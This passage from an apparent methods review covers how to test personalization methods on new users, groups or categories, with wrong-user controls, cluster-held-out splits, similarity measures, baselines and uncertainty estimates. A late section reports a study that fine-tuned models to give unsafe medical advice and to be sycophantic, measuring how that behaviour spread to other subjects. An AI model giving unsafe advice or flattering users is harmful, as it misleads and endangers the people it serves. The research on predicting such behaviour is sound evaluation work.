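Researchers often check for personalization with a *wrong-user control*, which replaces a user's history with someone else's and measures the loss of accuracy. If accuracy stays the same, the method wasn't using anything specific to the user. A large loss is harder to interpret, because another person's history usually covers different subjects. If the political journalist gets a food writer's history, the model may predict "food & drink" more often and become less accurate, even if it never learned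 anything about the journalist beyond an interest in politics.

Romanova and colleagues therefore used several control histories, each more similar to the user's own than the last. They kept a 3-billion-parameter language model frozen and trained an add-on that compresses six of a user's past articles into eight vectors for the model to use. The task was to sort news articles into 15 categories, with 1,605 test articles from 323 users. They trained the add-on with three random seeds, then changed only the histories.

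One replacement history came from a random user. Another came from a similar user, with users paired to make the texts of their histories as similar as possible overall. The closest replacements were synthetic histories, each made of six articles by other users. In one version, the articles' average text vector was close to that of the real history. A stricter version also matched the category of each article.

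| History | Text similarity to own history | Accuracy | Advantage of own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own | 1 | 79.4% | – |
| Synthetic, matched on text and categories | 0.941 | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| Synthetic, matched on text | 0.948 | 78.2% | 1.2 points |
| None, in training or testing | – | 77.1% | 2.3 points |
| Similar user's | 0.900 | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| Hidden during testing only | – | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
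| Random user's | 0.834 | 69.2% | 10.1 points |

The standard control replaces the user's history with a random user's, and the gap between the two is 10.1 points. Most of that gap is harm done by the wrong history, because a random user's history was 7.9 points worse than no history. A model trained without histories is a better baseline for measuring the benefit of the right history, because it is what a developer without histories would build. Against that baseline, the benefit was 2.3 points. Hiding the history from a model that had learned to rely on it made the benefit look about twice as large.

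Much of the 10.1-point gap came from subject matter. When Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the category labels of the six articles, the user's own labels beat a random user's by 8.7 points, or 86% of the original gap. The user's history also helped only when the new article's category was already among the six. Showing the history instead of hiding it improved results by 9.7 points for those articles and worsened them by 0.7 points for the others.

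With the stricter synthetic history, which contains none of the user's own articles, the model still beat the one trained without histories by more than a point. Other people's articles on the same subjects could therefore account for over half of the 2.3-point benefit. The remaining 0.9 points may not reflect personal preferences either, since a synthetic history combines articles by about six authors and may be less coherent than a real one. The 0.9 is also uncertain. Resampling both seeds and users gives an interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points, and using only the differences between seeds gives −0.3 to 2.1.

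### When the users are new

Of the 323 users in this test, 314 had also supplied training articles. The model may identify one of these users from their history and draw on what it learned in training about the topics that person usually writes about.

Romanova and colleagues trained another set of models, always pairing each user with the history of the same similar user. These models scored 78.9%, almost as high as the models trained on users' own histories. When the researchers then gave them the users' own histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The models may have learned to use the borrowed histories just to identify users, or they may have learned something useful from their content. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that models can score well on existing users without those users' own histories.

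To test on new users, they split the 323 people in half, trained a model on each half, and tested each model on both halves. The table gives the advantage of the user's own history in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Compared with | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
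| Synthetic history, matched on text and categories | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |
| Hidden history | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

For unseen users, using their own history was hardly better than using a similar user's or hiding the history altogether. The method may therefore have given them almost no benefit whose source a wrong-user control could identify. A researcher who ran only the standard control on these users would find a loss of 7.9 points and might conclude that the method adapts well to new people.

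The result doesn't prove that the benefit for new users is zero. The interval allows an advantage of up to 2.2 points over a similar user's history, which is about as large as the whole benefit of having a history in the main experiment. Each model also trained on only half of the users, and might have learned to use a new person's history better if it had trained on more. Romanova and colleagues didn't train a separate model without histories for each half, so the true benefit over such a model is unknown. The intervals for seen and unseen users also overlap, so the drop from 3.2 to 0.65 is uncertain.

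Another of their results suggests that some of the advantage doesn't depend on having seen the user in training. They put the histories into the prompt of the frozen language model as plain text. The model scored 66.2% with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's and 58.3% with a random user's. Since it had no training users, the 2.3-point advantage of the user's own history over a similar user's can't come from having trained on that user, but it could come from a closer match in topic.

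The findings also rest mainly on one task, which the benchmark's creators have since replaced with movie tagging. In a small test of movie tagging on unseen users, with a single seed, accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. Having a history helped, but whose history it was made almost no difference. Any history may help by showing the model what the tags look like and how people use them. On four other tasks, including choosing citations and writing headlines, the effect of histories was too small to grade.

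### When a similar history does the most harm

Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025), in *PRIME*, also graded their replacements by similarity and found nearly the opposite pattern. Their data come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The model has to pick, from ten replies to a post, the one that persuaded the post's author. Each author has a written profile and a separate adapter trained on that author's earlier discussions, and the researchers replaced both with another author's.

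Every replacement lowered performance, as expected if the method had learned something about each author. But the loss was greatest with the profiles of similar authors and smaller with those of dissimilar ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two people can post about the same subjects and still find different arguments convincing. A similar author's adapter would then confidently apply the wrong preferences, while a dissimilar author's would be mostly irrelevant to the post, so the model would rely on its general knowledge.

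The two studies probably differ because topic plays a different role in each task. In news categorization, the topic is nearly the same as the category the model has to predict, so a similar user's history is likely to contain the right category. On the forum, Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by what users posted about, but the model had to predict what persuades them. The history of a user who posts about the same topics can therefore be misleading. This problem affects any test that uses text similarity to decide which users are alike, including one that uses it to hold out clusters.

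The forum test set has only 133 posts from 41 authors. The standard error of a single accuracy is therefore about 3.6 points, so the order of the replacements could be partly due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also removed 194 other posts that two unpersonalized models could often get right. This was a reasonable way to find posts that need personalization, but it probably makes personalization look more useful than it would be on ordinary posts.

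All 41 authors were existing users with long histories, averaging about 180 discussions each. Each author's adapter was trained only on that author's data, so similar authors couldn't have raised the scores. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can learn something specific to a person from a long history, but it doesn't show how well a method adapts to new users from a few examples.

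In an earlier study, *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization of Large Language Models*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the person from the topic by varying the two independently. They gave a small language model one past item from either the user or a pool of other users' items, chosen either at random or for its relevance to the current request. They fine-tuned a separate model for each of the four combinations.

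Across six tasks, relevant items from other users improved results on two and made them worse on the other four. Relevant items from the user's own history helped on almost all six. On most tasks, even a random item from the user worked better than a relevant one from another user. Wu and colleagues conclude that information about the person matters more than similarity to the request.

A less strict comparison with other users may explain why the news results seem to conflict with this. Wu and colleagues searched a random pool about the size of an average user's history, so the best match in it may have been much less relevant than the best match in the user's own history. A random item from the user's history also reflects that user's usual topics. Romanova and colleagues matched topics far more closely, and the advantage of using the user's own history shrank as the match improved. Wu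 and colleagues might have found the same if they had searched the histories of similar users.

The two studies agree more closely on which part of a history is useful. Wu and colleagues found that a user's past responses, such as the tags they had given to films, worked about as well as complete entries, or better, on three of four tasks. The exception was product ratings, where past scores mean little without the reviews. In the news experiment, labels alone also reproduced most of the gap between users. A model may therefore gain mainly by learning which answers a person tends to give. That tendency can reflect a real preference, as when someone calls many films "dark comedy", or just what the person happens to write about or watch.

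### Testing on isolated clusters of users

A wrong-user control swaps in another user's history but keeps the same training users. Tan and colleagues instead tested their hypernetwork method, Profile-to-PEFT, on both isolated and random users.

They turned each profile into a vector and grouped the users into clusters. For one test set, they drew users at random from every cluster in proportion to its size, so that the set mirrored the whole population. For the other, they chose small clusters far from the rest and kept everyone in those clusters out of training. If a cluster was too large for the test set, they took the users farthest from its centre.

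The method raised average accuracy on three classification tasks by 7.5 points over the unadapted language model for the random users, but by only 4.9 points for the isolated ones. Final accuracy was almost identical, at 58.0% for the random users and 58.1% for the isolated ones. This doesn't show that the method works equally well for unusual people, because the isolated users' answers were easier to predict to begin with. The unadapted model scored 53.2% on them and 50.5% on the random users.

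This fall looks like a sign of category leakage, but another method in the same study gives a reason to doubt that. That method puts the user's whole history into the prompt, so there are no training users for the test users to resemble. The table shows both methods' percentage-point gains over the unadapted model for two sizes of language model.

| Language model | Method | Gain for random users | Gain for isolated users |
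|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Profile-to-PEFT | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | Whole history in the prompt | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 billion parameters | Profile-to-PEFT | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| 3 billion parameters | Whole history in the prompt | 14.1 | 14.9 |

With the larger model, the gain from the prompt was 2.7 points smaller for isolated users than for random ones, and the gain from Profile-to-PEFT fell by about as much. The isolated users were therefore probably harder to improve on for reasons unrelated to the training data. An adapter trained only on each user's own history dropped even further, from a gain of 6.3 points for random users to a loss of 0.4 for isolated ones. With the smaller model, however, Profile-to-PEFT lost 1.7 points while the prompt gained 0.8, as one would expect if Profile-to-PEFT depended on similar training users.

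These differences are small given how little data there is. The news test sets have 32 users each, and the citation test sets have about 250 questions each, so a single accuracy on citations has a standard error of about 3 points. The averages also combine tasks with very different results. With the larger model, the gain from Profile-to-PEFT fell from 6.4 points to 0.8 on citations, but only from 9.7 to 9.4 on movie tagging.

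Results on other kinds of task are mixed too. In text generation, scored by word overlap with the user's real text, Profile-to-PEFT was 1.2 points ahead of the whole-history prompt for random users and 0.8 points behind it for isolated ones. In predicting product ratings, it was behind for random users and ahead for isolated ones. The study provides no consistent evidence that the method needs similar users in its training data. That is encouraging if distance between written profiles reflects distance between preferences, but the forum results are a reason not to assume that it does.

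### Someone else's profile

Tan and colleagues also disrupted the isolated users' profiles to see how much the profiles mattered. Classification accuracy was 58.1% with the correct profile, 57.0% with a "random user profile" and 53.5% with a "shuffled" one. The unadapted model scored 53.2%.

The paper doesn't define "random" or "shuffled", and the conclusion depends heavily on what they mean. If a random profile is another user's, it preserved 3.8 of the 4.9 points of gain, and most of the improvement would come from something users have in common, such as a better grasp of the task. But if "shuffled" means that the researchers swapped profiles among users, the wrong profile removed nearly all of the gain, and the method depended strongly on having the right one. Shuffling might instead mean scrambling the text within each profile, which would test whether the profile has to make sense rather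 than whether it has to belong to the user.

The random profile preserved about nine-tenths of the reduction in error for product ratings, but only about a third of the gain over the unadapted model for text generation. The text generation results therefore give less support to the idea that any profile would work about as well. Another user's profile may be a poorer guide to a user's writing style than to the categories they tend to choose.

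A model trained on the same tasks without profiles helps separate learning the task from learning about users, as the model trained without histories does in the news experiment. The model without profiles scored 52.2% on the random users and 53.6% on the isolated ones. Profile-to-PEFT scored 5.8 and 4.5 points higher, so training on the tasks alone doesn't explain its advantage. This comparison can't show how much of the advantage depends on having the right person's profile. Measuring that would require replacing the profile with a clearly defined substitute.

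### More kinds of users, or just more users

Tan and colleagues then found that increasing the number of training users from 20% to 100% of those available made little difference, but drawing them from 50 clusters instead of 10 improved results on both test sets. For classification, the F1 score on isolated users rose from about 0.508 to 0.560. The unadapted model scored 0.525, so training on users from only 10 clusters apparently made predictions for isolated users worse than no adaptation.

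These results fit the Gaussian model described earlier, in which the first relative helps far more than additional ones and relying on a false relative can be worse than having none.

The improvement might also come from a more varied training set, which could teach the network a better general rule for turning profiles into adapters. That would help even people unlike anyone in the training set. Adding clusters increases variety and also makes a close match more likely, so researchers can't separate the two effects using the overall score alone. They could check whether the improvement is concentrated among test users close to the newly added clusters. If people far from every added cluster improved just as much, that would be good evidence that the method had learned a general rule.

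## How to build and report a held-out test that supports the claim

A held-out test supports a claim about new users, groups or tasks if its test categories are about as far from the training data as the categories in the claim. Researchers can arrange this in seven steps:

1. State the target population, and whether the claim covers new questions as well as new categories.
2. Choose a measure of similarity between categories.
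3. Measure how close the test categories and a sample of the target population are to the training categories.
4. If the target population is further away, hold out whole clusters of similar categories.
5. Score simple baselines on the same test categories.
6. Plot the scores against distance from the training data.
7. Compute uncertainty over categories or clusters, not over answers.

The target population should be specific enough to sample from, such as "adults in Kenya who sign up next year and rate ten responses each" rather than "new users." The claim should also state the number of context examples, because related training categories help most when there are few examples.

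The sample from the target population can be small. If 40 of 50 sampled people had no close match among the training users, the true share of such people in the population would probably be between 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to choose a split. To find a person's closest match, researchers need only that person's context examples, not the further answers needed to score the method. Test users and target users should supply the same number of answers, because with only a few answers almost anyone will match some training user by chance.

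When researchers can't sample the target population, dates may help them choose a split. *Benchmarking drug–drug interaction prediction methods* (2025) used approval dates to separate older drugs from newer ones, then checked how closely eight kinds of split matched this real division. It rated the match low for random splits, medium for two similarity-based splits and high for its own cluster-based split. A company could make the same check with customers who joined before and after a certain date.

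### Choosing a measure of similarity

| Measure | What it compares | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Answer distributions | Answers to the same questions | Most groups look alike because they share the population's general opinions |
| Profile embeddings | Text vectors made from descriptions or histories | People who write about the same topics can have opposite preferences |
| Shared members | The fraction of one group that also belongs to another | Groups can agree without sharing members, as Australians and New Zealanders often do |
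| Known ancestry | Language family, region or, for AI models, the developer | Related categories can disagree, and unrelated ones can agree |

Answer distributions are usually the best choice, since they are closest to what the method has to predict. Subtracting the overall average before comparing them avoids giving high similarity scores to groups that depart from that average in opposite directions. Suppose 60% of all respondents, 64% of one group and 56% of another say yes to a question. Without the subtraction, the alignment score that Zhao and colleagues use would give the two groups a similarity of 0.92.

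Clustering by answers can also unbalance a test. Joeres and colleagues warn that if similarity is correlated with the outcome, a split may put most of one outcome on the same side, which makes the results too pessimistic. For example, a preference test could hold out nearly everyone who likes short answers. Most methods would then do badly, even though few target populations are that uniform. Joeres and colleagues recommend keeping the mix of outcomes equal on both sides of the split.

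Text descriptions are available for more users, but researchers have to decide which descriptions mean the same thing. In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) split ALOE, a set of conversations in which users gradually reveal their preferences, so that no cluster of preferences was in both training and test. They first standardized the descriptions, treating a preference for concise answers and a liking for brief explanations as the same, but vegetarians and vegans as different. If the clustering also separates vegetarians from vegans, a vegan in the test set could still have close matches in training.

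Researchers can check a similarity measure before using it. For each pair of training categories, they can predict one category's answers by copying the other's. If the error doesn't fall as similarity rises, the measure is a poor guide to which categories to hold out together.

### How DataSAIL chooses a split

DataSAIL, the software that Joeres and colleagues built, looks for the split with the least similarity between its parts. It minimizes

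L(π) = Σ [π(x) ≠ π(x′)] · sim(x, x′) · κ(x) · κ(x′)

where the sum is over all pairs of items and π(x) is the part of the split that contains x. The bracket is 1 if the two items are in different parts and 0 if they are in the same one. An item can be a single category or a cluster, and κ is the number of categories in it.

Suppose Liberals and Democrats have a similarity of 0.9, as do Conservatives and Republicans, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. Training on Liberals and Conservatives and testing on Democrats and Republicans gives L = 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2. Training on Liberals and Democrats and testing on Conservatives and Republicans gives L = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so DataSAIL would choose the second split.

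Putting everything in training would reduce L to zero, so the user also sets a size for each part. With a tolerance of 10%, each part must reach at least 90% of its requested size. Another constraint can keep the mix of outcomes similar across the parts. Joeres and colleagues prove that finding the best split is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time. DataSAIL therefore finds an approximate solution:

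1. Compute the similarity between every two categories.
2. Group the categories into K clusters.
3. Treat each cluster as a single item, and use an integer programming solver (software that optimizes over yes-or-no choices) to find the assignment with the lowest L.
4. Put each category in the part to which the solver assigned its cluster.

On one dataset of molecules, about 50 clusters gave good splits, and using more than 150 didn't improve them further. The 22 survey groups wouldn't need this approximation, because there are only 7,315 ways to choose four test groups from 22 and a computer could check them all.

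Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026), in *Addendum*, compared DataSAIL with the splits that came with several datasets. They divided L by the total similarity in the dataset to get a score between 0 and 1. On Tox21, a dataset about toxic chemicals, a random split scored 0.333 and DataSAIL scored 0.222. A random split's score depends on the sizes of its parts. Splitting the data randomly into 80%, 10% and 10% separates about 34% of all pairs, so 0.333 is roughly what one gets by ignoring similarity. DataSAIL did worse than the split that came with a dataset of protein pairs (0.014 against 0.007), so researchers should check the score instead of assuming the software found the best split.

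The total similarity between training and test categories can be low even when one test category closely matches a training category. That one match can matter more than many weak resemblances. Researchers who use DataSAIL for an adaptive method should therefore also report each test category's similarity to its closest training category.

### A published before-and-after result

In *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina (2026) used DataSAIL to re-examine four models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a given small molecule. The original split kept similar enzymes apart but allowed the same molecules in both the training and test sets. The researchers retrained every model on several new splits. The table shows the results for FusionESP, the best model on the original split. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random true pair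 above a random false one, so guessing gets 0.5.

| What the split keeps apart | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar enzymes (original split) | 0.955 | 93.3% | 73.8% |
| Clusters of enzymes | 0.912 | 88.9% | 73.7% |
| Individual molecules | 0.724 | 76.0% | 69.8% |
| Clusters of molecules | 0.550 | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| Clusters of enzymes and of molecules | 0.543 | 72.8% | 73.3% |

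Tests of adaptive methods can leak through users or prompts, and a careful split by one can leave leakage through the other. The same problem arose in testing a model of enzymes and molecules. Holding out individual molecules, which is like holding out individual users, lowered the AUROC to 0.724, but much of the remaining performance came from similar molecules in training. Holding out whole clusters of molecules brought the model close to guessing, while clustering the enzymes instead made little difference. A researcher who split the data only by enzyme similarity would have concluded that the model generalizes well.

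The strictest split discards every pair whose enzyme and molecule fall on different sides, so the model might have done worse just because it had less data. To check, Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues applied the original splitting method to the same reduced dataset. The AUROC was 0.944, so the loss of data explains very little of the drop.

The dataset may exaggerate how badly the model handles new molecules. Its creators made the false pairs by replacing each real molecule with three similar ones, so the model has to make finer distinctions than many real uses require.

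### Three baselines

The table shows that always answering "no" gets 73.3%; without that baseline, an accuracy of 72.8% might seem respectable. Tests of adaptive methods likewise need to compare results with the population average, the unadapted model and the nearest-category baseline. A method that can't beat the average answer of the training categories has shown no useful adaptation.

The nearest-category baseline addresses leakage most directly, because it shows how well a method could score just by copying the most similar training category. A stronger version averages several close matches, and researchers choose how many using only the training categories. Copying works only if the training and held-out categories share the same questions, so for new questions researchers would have to apply the closest category's trained reward model or adapter instead.

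Suppose the population average scores 0.90, the nearest-category baseline 0.93 and the adaptive method 0.94. Copying a similar category then gets three-quarters of the method's gain over the average. The method might also work by copying, or it might have learned a general rule that happens to do about as well. Test categories without a close match among the training categories can help separate these explanations, because a general rule should still work there and copying should fail.

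### Plotting scores against distance

A single split tests a method at one level of resemblance between training and test items. *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents Spectra, which creates a series of splits with decreasing overlap, retrains the model on each, and plots its score. The paper defines overlap as the share of test items that resemble a training item.

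Their results show that labels alone are a poor guide to the overlap between training and test sets. In one benchmark, a split by protein family still had an overlap of 97%. Splitting by superfamily, a broader grouping, reduced the overlap to 71%, and the accuracy of two models fell by half. Models also differed in how their performance changed as overlap decreased. In predicting resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin, logistic regression fell from an AUROC above 0.9 to 0.5, while three neural networks stayed above 0.7.

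Retraining at every level took between an hour and five days per curve in their experiments. A faster version trains the method once and groups the test users by their distance from the closest training user. Distant users may also be harder to predict for other reasons, so the plot should include the baselines. If the unadapted model's score falls just as steeply, distance from the training users probably isn't causing the drop.

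The plot also allows researchers to estimate the score for a different population. In this invented example, most test users are near a training user, but most of the target population is not:

| Distance from closest training user | Accuracy | Share of test users | Share of target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 68% | 70% | 30% |
| Middle | 63% | 20% | 30% |
| Far | 57% | 10% | 40% |

The test's average accuracy is 65.9%, but weighting by the target population gives 62.1%. The weighted figure assumes that test users and target users at the same distance are equally easy to predict. Weighting also can't estimate accuracy for target users who are further away than anyone in the test. Ektefaie and colleagues summarize their curves by the area under them, which weights all levels of overlap equally. That area is useful for comparing models in general, but it doesn't estimate accuracy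 for any particular population.

Scores that vary widely at the same distance suggest that the similarity measure leaves out a relevant factor. Ektefaie and colleagues found that one model's AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across splits with the same setting. Part of the variation depended on whether the training and test mutations covered the same stretch of a gene, which their measure did not include.

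### Computing uncertainty over clusters

Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, the sample size is 30. If the people fall into a few clusters and the claim is about new clusters, the effective sample size is even smaller. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty with a *cluster bootstrap*. They repeatedly draw whole clusters at random with replacement, recalculate the average score each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

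*CRC-TrustBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting colorectal cancer from gut bacteria, shows how wide such intervals can be. One model had an AUROC of 0.874 on a random split of people and averaged 0.821 when each country was held out in turn. The interval for that average, found by resampling countries, was 0.773 to 0.877, which includes the random split's score. That score was also higher than the average of 0.857 across thirty other random splits. Using their average instead reduces the apparent drop in AUROC on a new country from 0.053 to 0.036.

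With fewer than about ten clusters, the bootstrap usually gives intervals that are too narrow, so it is better to list every cluster's score.

### Applying the procedure to the 22 survey groups

Suppose the claim is that a method can predict the opinions of American groups defined by a characteristic that was absent from training. The test should then hold out all groups defined by related characteristics together. One possible division is:

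| Block | Groups |
|---|---|
| Politics | Democrat, Republican, Liberal, Moderate, Conservative |
| Race and religion | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Protestant, Jewish, Hindu, Muslim, Atheist |
| Education and income | College graduate, less than high school, high income, low income |
| Sex | Male, Female |
| Region | Northeast, South |

This keeps each party with its matching ideology. It also keeps Male with Female, because the answers of one would reveal the answers of the other if they were separated. Race and religion are in the same block because most American Hindus are Asian. Some correlations between blocks remain, such as the one between atheists and liberals, so researchers should still measure and report how similar the groups' answers are.

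Researchers could hold out each block of related groups in turn. Holding out race and religion leaves 13 training groups, while holding out sex leaves 20, so they should train on 13 groups every time to keep the results comparable. To measure how much training on a related group helps, they could then replace one of the 13 groups with Liberal and see how much the score for Democrat improves.

Holding out blocks doesn't separate the respondents, since Democrats still belong to the other training groups. Removing all Democrats from those groups would solve this but distort the groups, because the remaining college graduates would be mostly Republicans and independents. If Female were the test group, removing its members would leave only men in the training groups.

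It is better to divide the respondents at random before forming any groups. Researchers would calculate the training groups' averages from one half of the people, and take the test groups' context examples and scores from the other half. Because panel members answer several surveys, each person has to stay in the same half across all of them. No one's answers would then appear in both the training and test data, but each training group would still have its normal mix of members. Researchers would still need to hold out blocks, because liberal Democrats in one half resemble liberal Democrats in the other.

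The division makes estimates for small groups noisier. In a survey of 10,000 people, a group that makes up 0.7% of respondents, as Muslims do in this data, has 70 members. For an answer that half of the group chooses, the standard error is 6.0 percentage points with all 70 members and 8.5 with 35. Researchers could pool several surveys or leave the smallest groups out of the test.

Five blocks also give only a rough estimate. If block scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for their average would be ±2.5 points. Treating the 22 groups as independent, with the same standard deviation, would narrow it to ±0.9 points. The five-block test could detect a large failure on political groups, but not a 1-point difference between two methods.

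### Holding out whole model families

The same design works when the categories are AI models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to behave badly on one subject, for example by giving unsafe medical advice, and measured how far the behaviour spread to other subjects, such as home repairs. They found that a similar relationship held across models:

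Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, and α and β are constants for each pair of subjects. To test whether the relationship holds for a new model, they estimated the constants from four models and predicted the fifth. They then repeated the test holding out whole model families, so both sizes of Qwen2.5 were removed together.

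The predictions are scored by R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always predicting the held-out model's own average.

| Held out | Tests | Median R², unsafe advice | Median R², sycophancy | Median error, unsafe advice | Median error, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |
| One family | 72 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 11.2 points | 10.6 points |

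The predictions were useful but far from exact. For unsafe advice, R² was negative in 7 of the 50 single-model tests and 6 of the 40 family tests. In the example that Mukherjee and colleagues highlight, R² was −6.81 with an error of 14.3 percentage points. R² can be very negative when the true rates hardly vary, so the errors in percentage points are easier to interpret.

The small drop between the rows is weak evidence that related models barely matter. The three families other than Qwen each had only one model, so holding out the family was the same as holding out the model. This makes 54 of the 72 family tests identical to single-model tests. Only the 18 Qwen tests removed a related model, and they should be compared with the 36 single-model tests on Qwen. A stronger test would need several families with at least two models each.

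### Costs, and when to use a random split

Holding out clusters removes relatives of the test categories from the training data, but it also removes variety. This can matter a great deal, since Tan and colleagues found that training on more clusters of users helped more than training on more users. The tested model may therefore be worse than the model developers release after training on everything. A random split with the same number of training categories, as in the enzyme study, corrects for the amount of data but not for the lost variety.

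The result also depends on the clustering. Researchers can make a method look robust or fragile by trying several clusterings and reporting the one that suits their argument. They should fix the clustering before they see any scores, and ideally also report results for a second clustering based on a different measure. If the two results disagree, the method may handle one kind of unfamiliarity better than another.

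A cluster-separated split can also be harder than real use, as the dispute over forest maps showed. A random split is the right choice when the target population comes from the same source as the training categories, or when measurements show that it is as close to them as if it did. A random split is also reasonable when there are too few clusters for a useful estimate, if researchers limit the claim to new categories from the same source.
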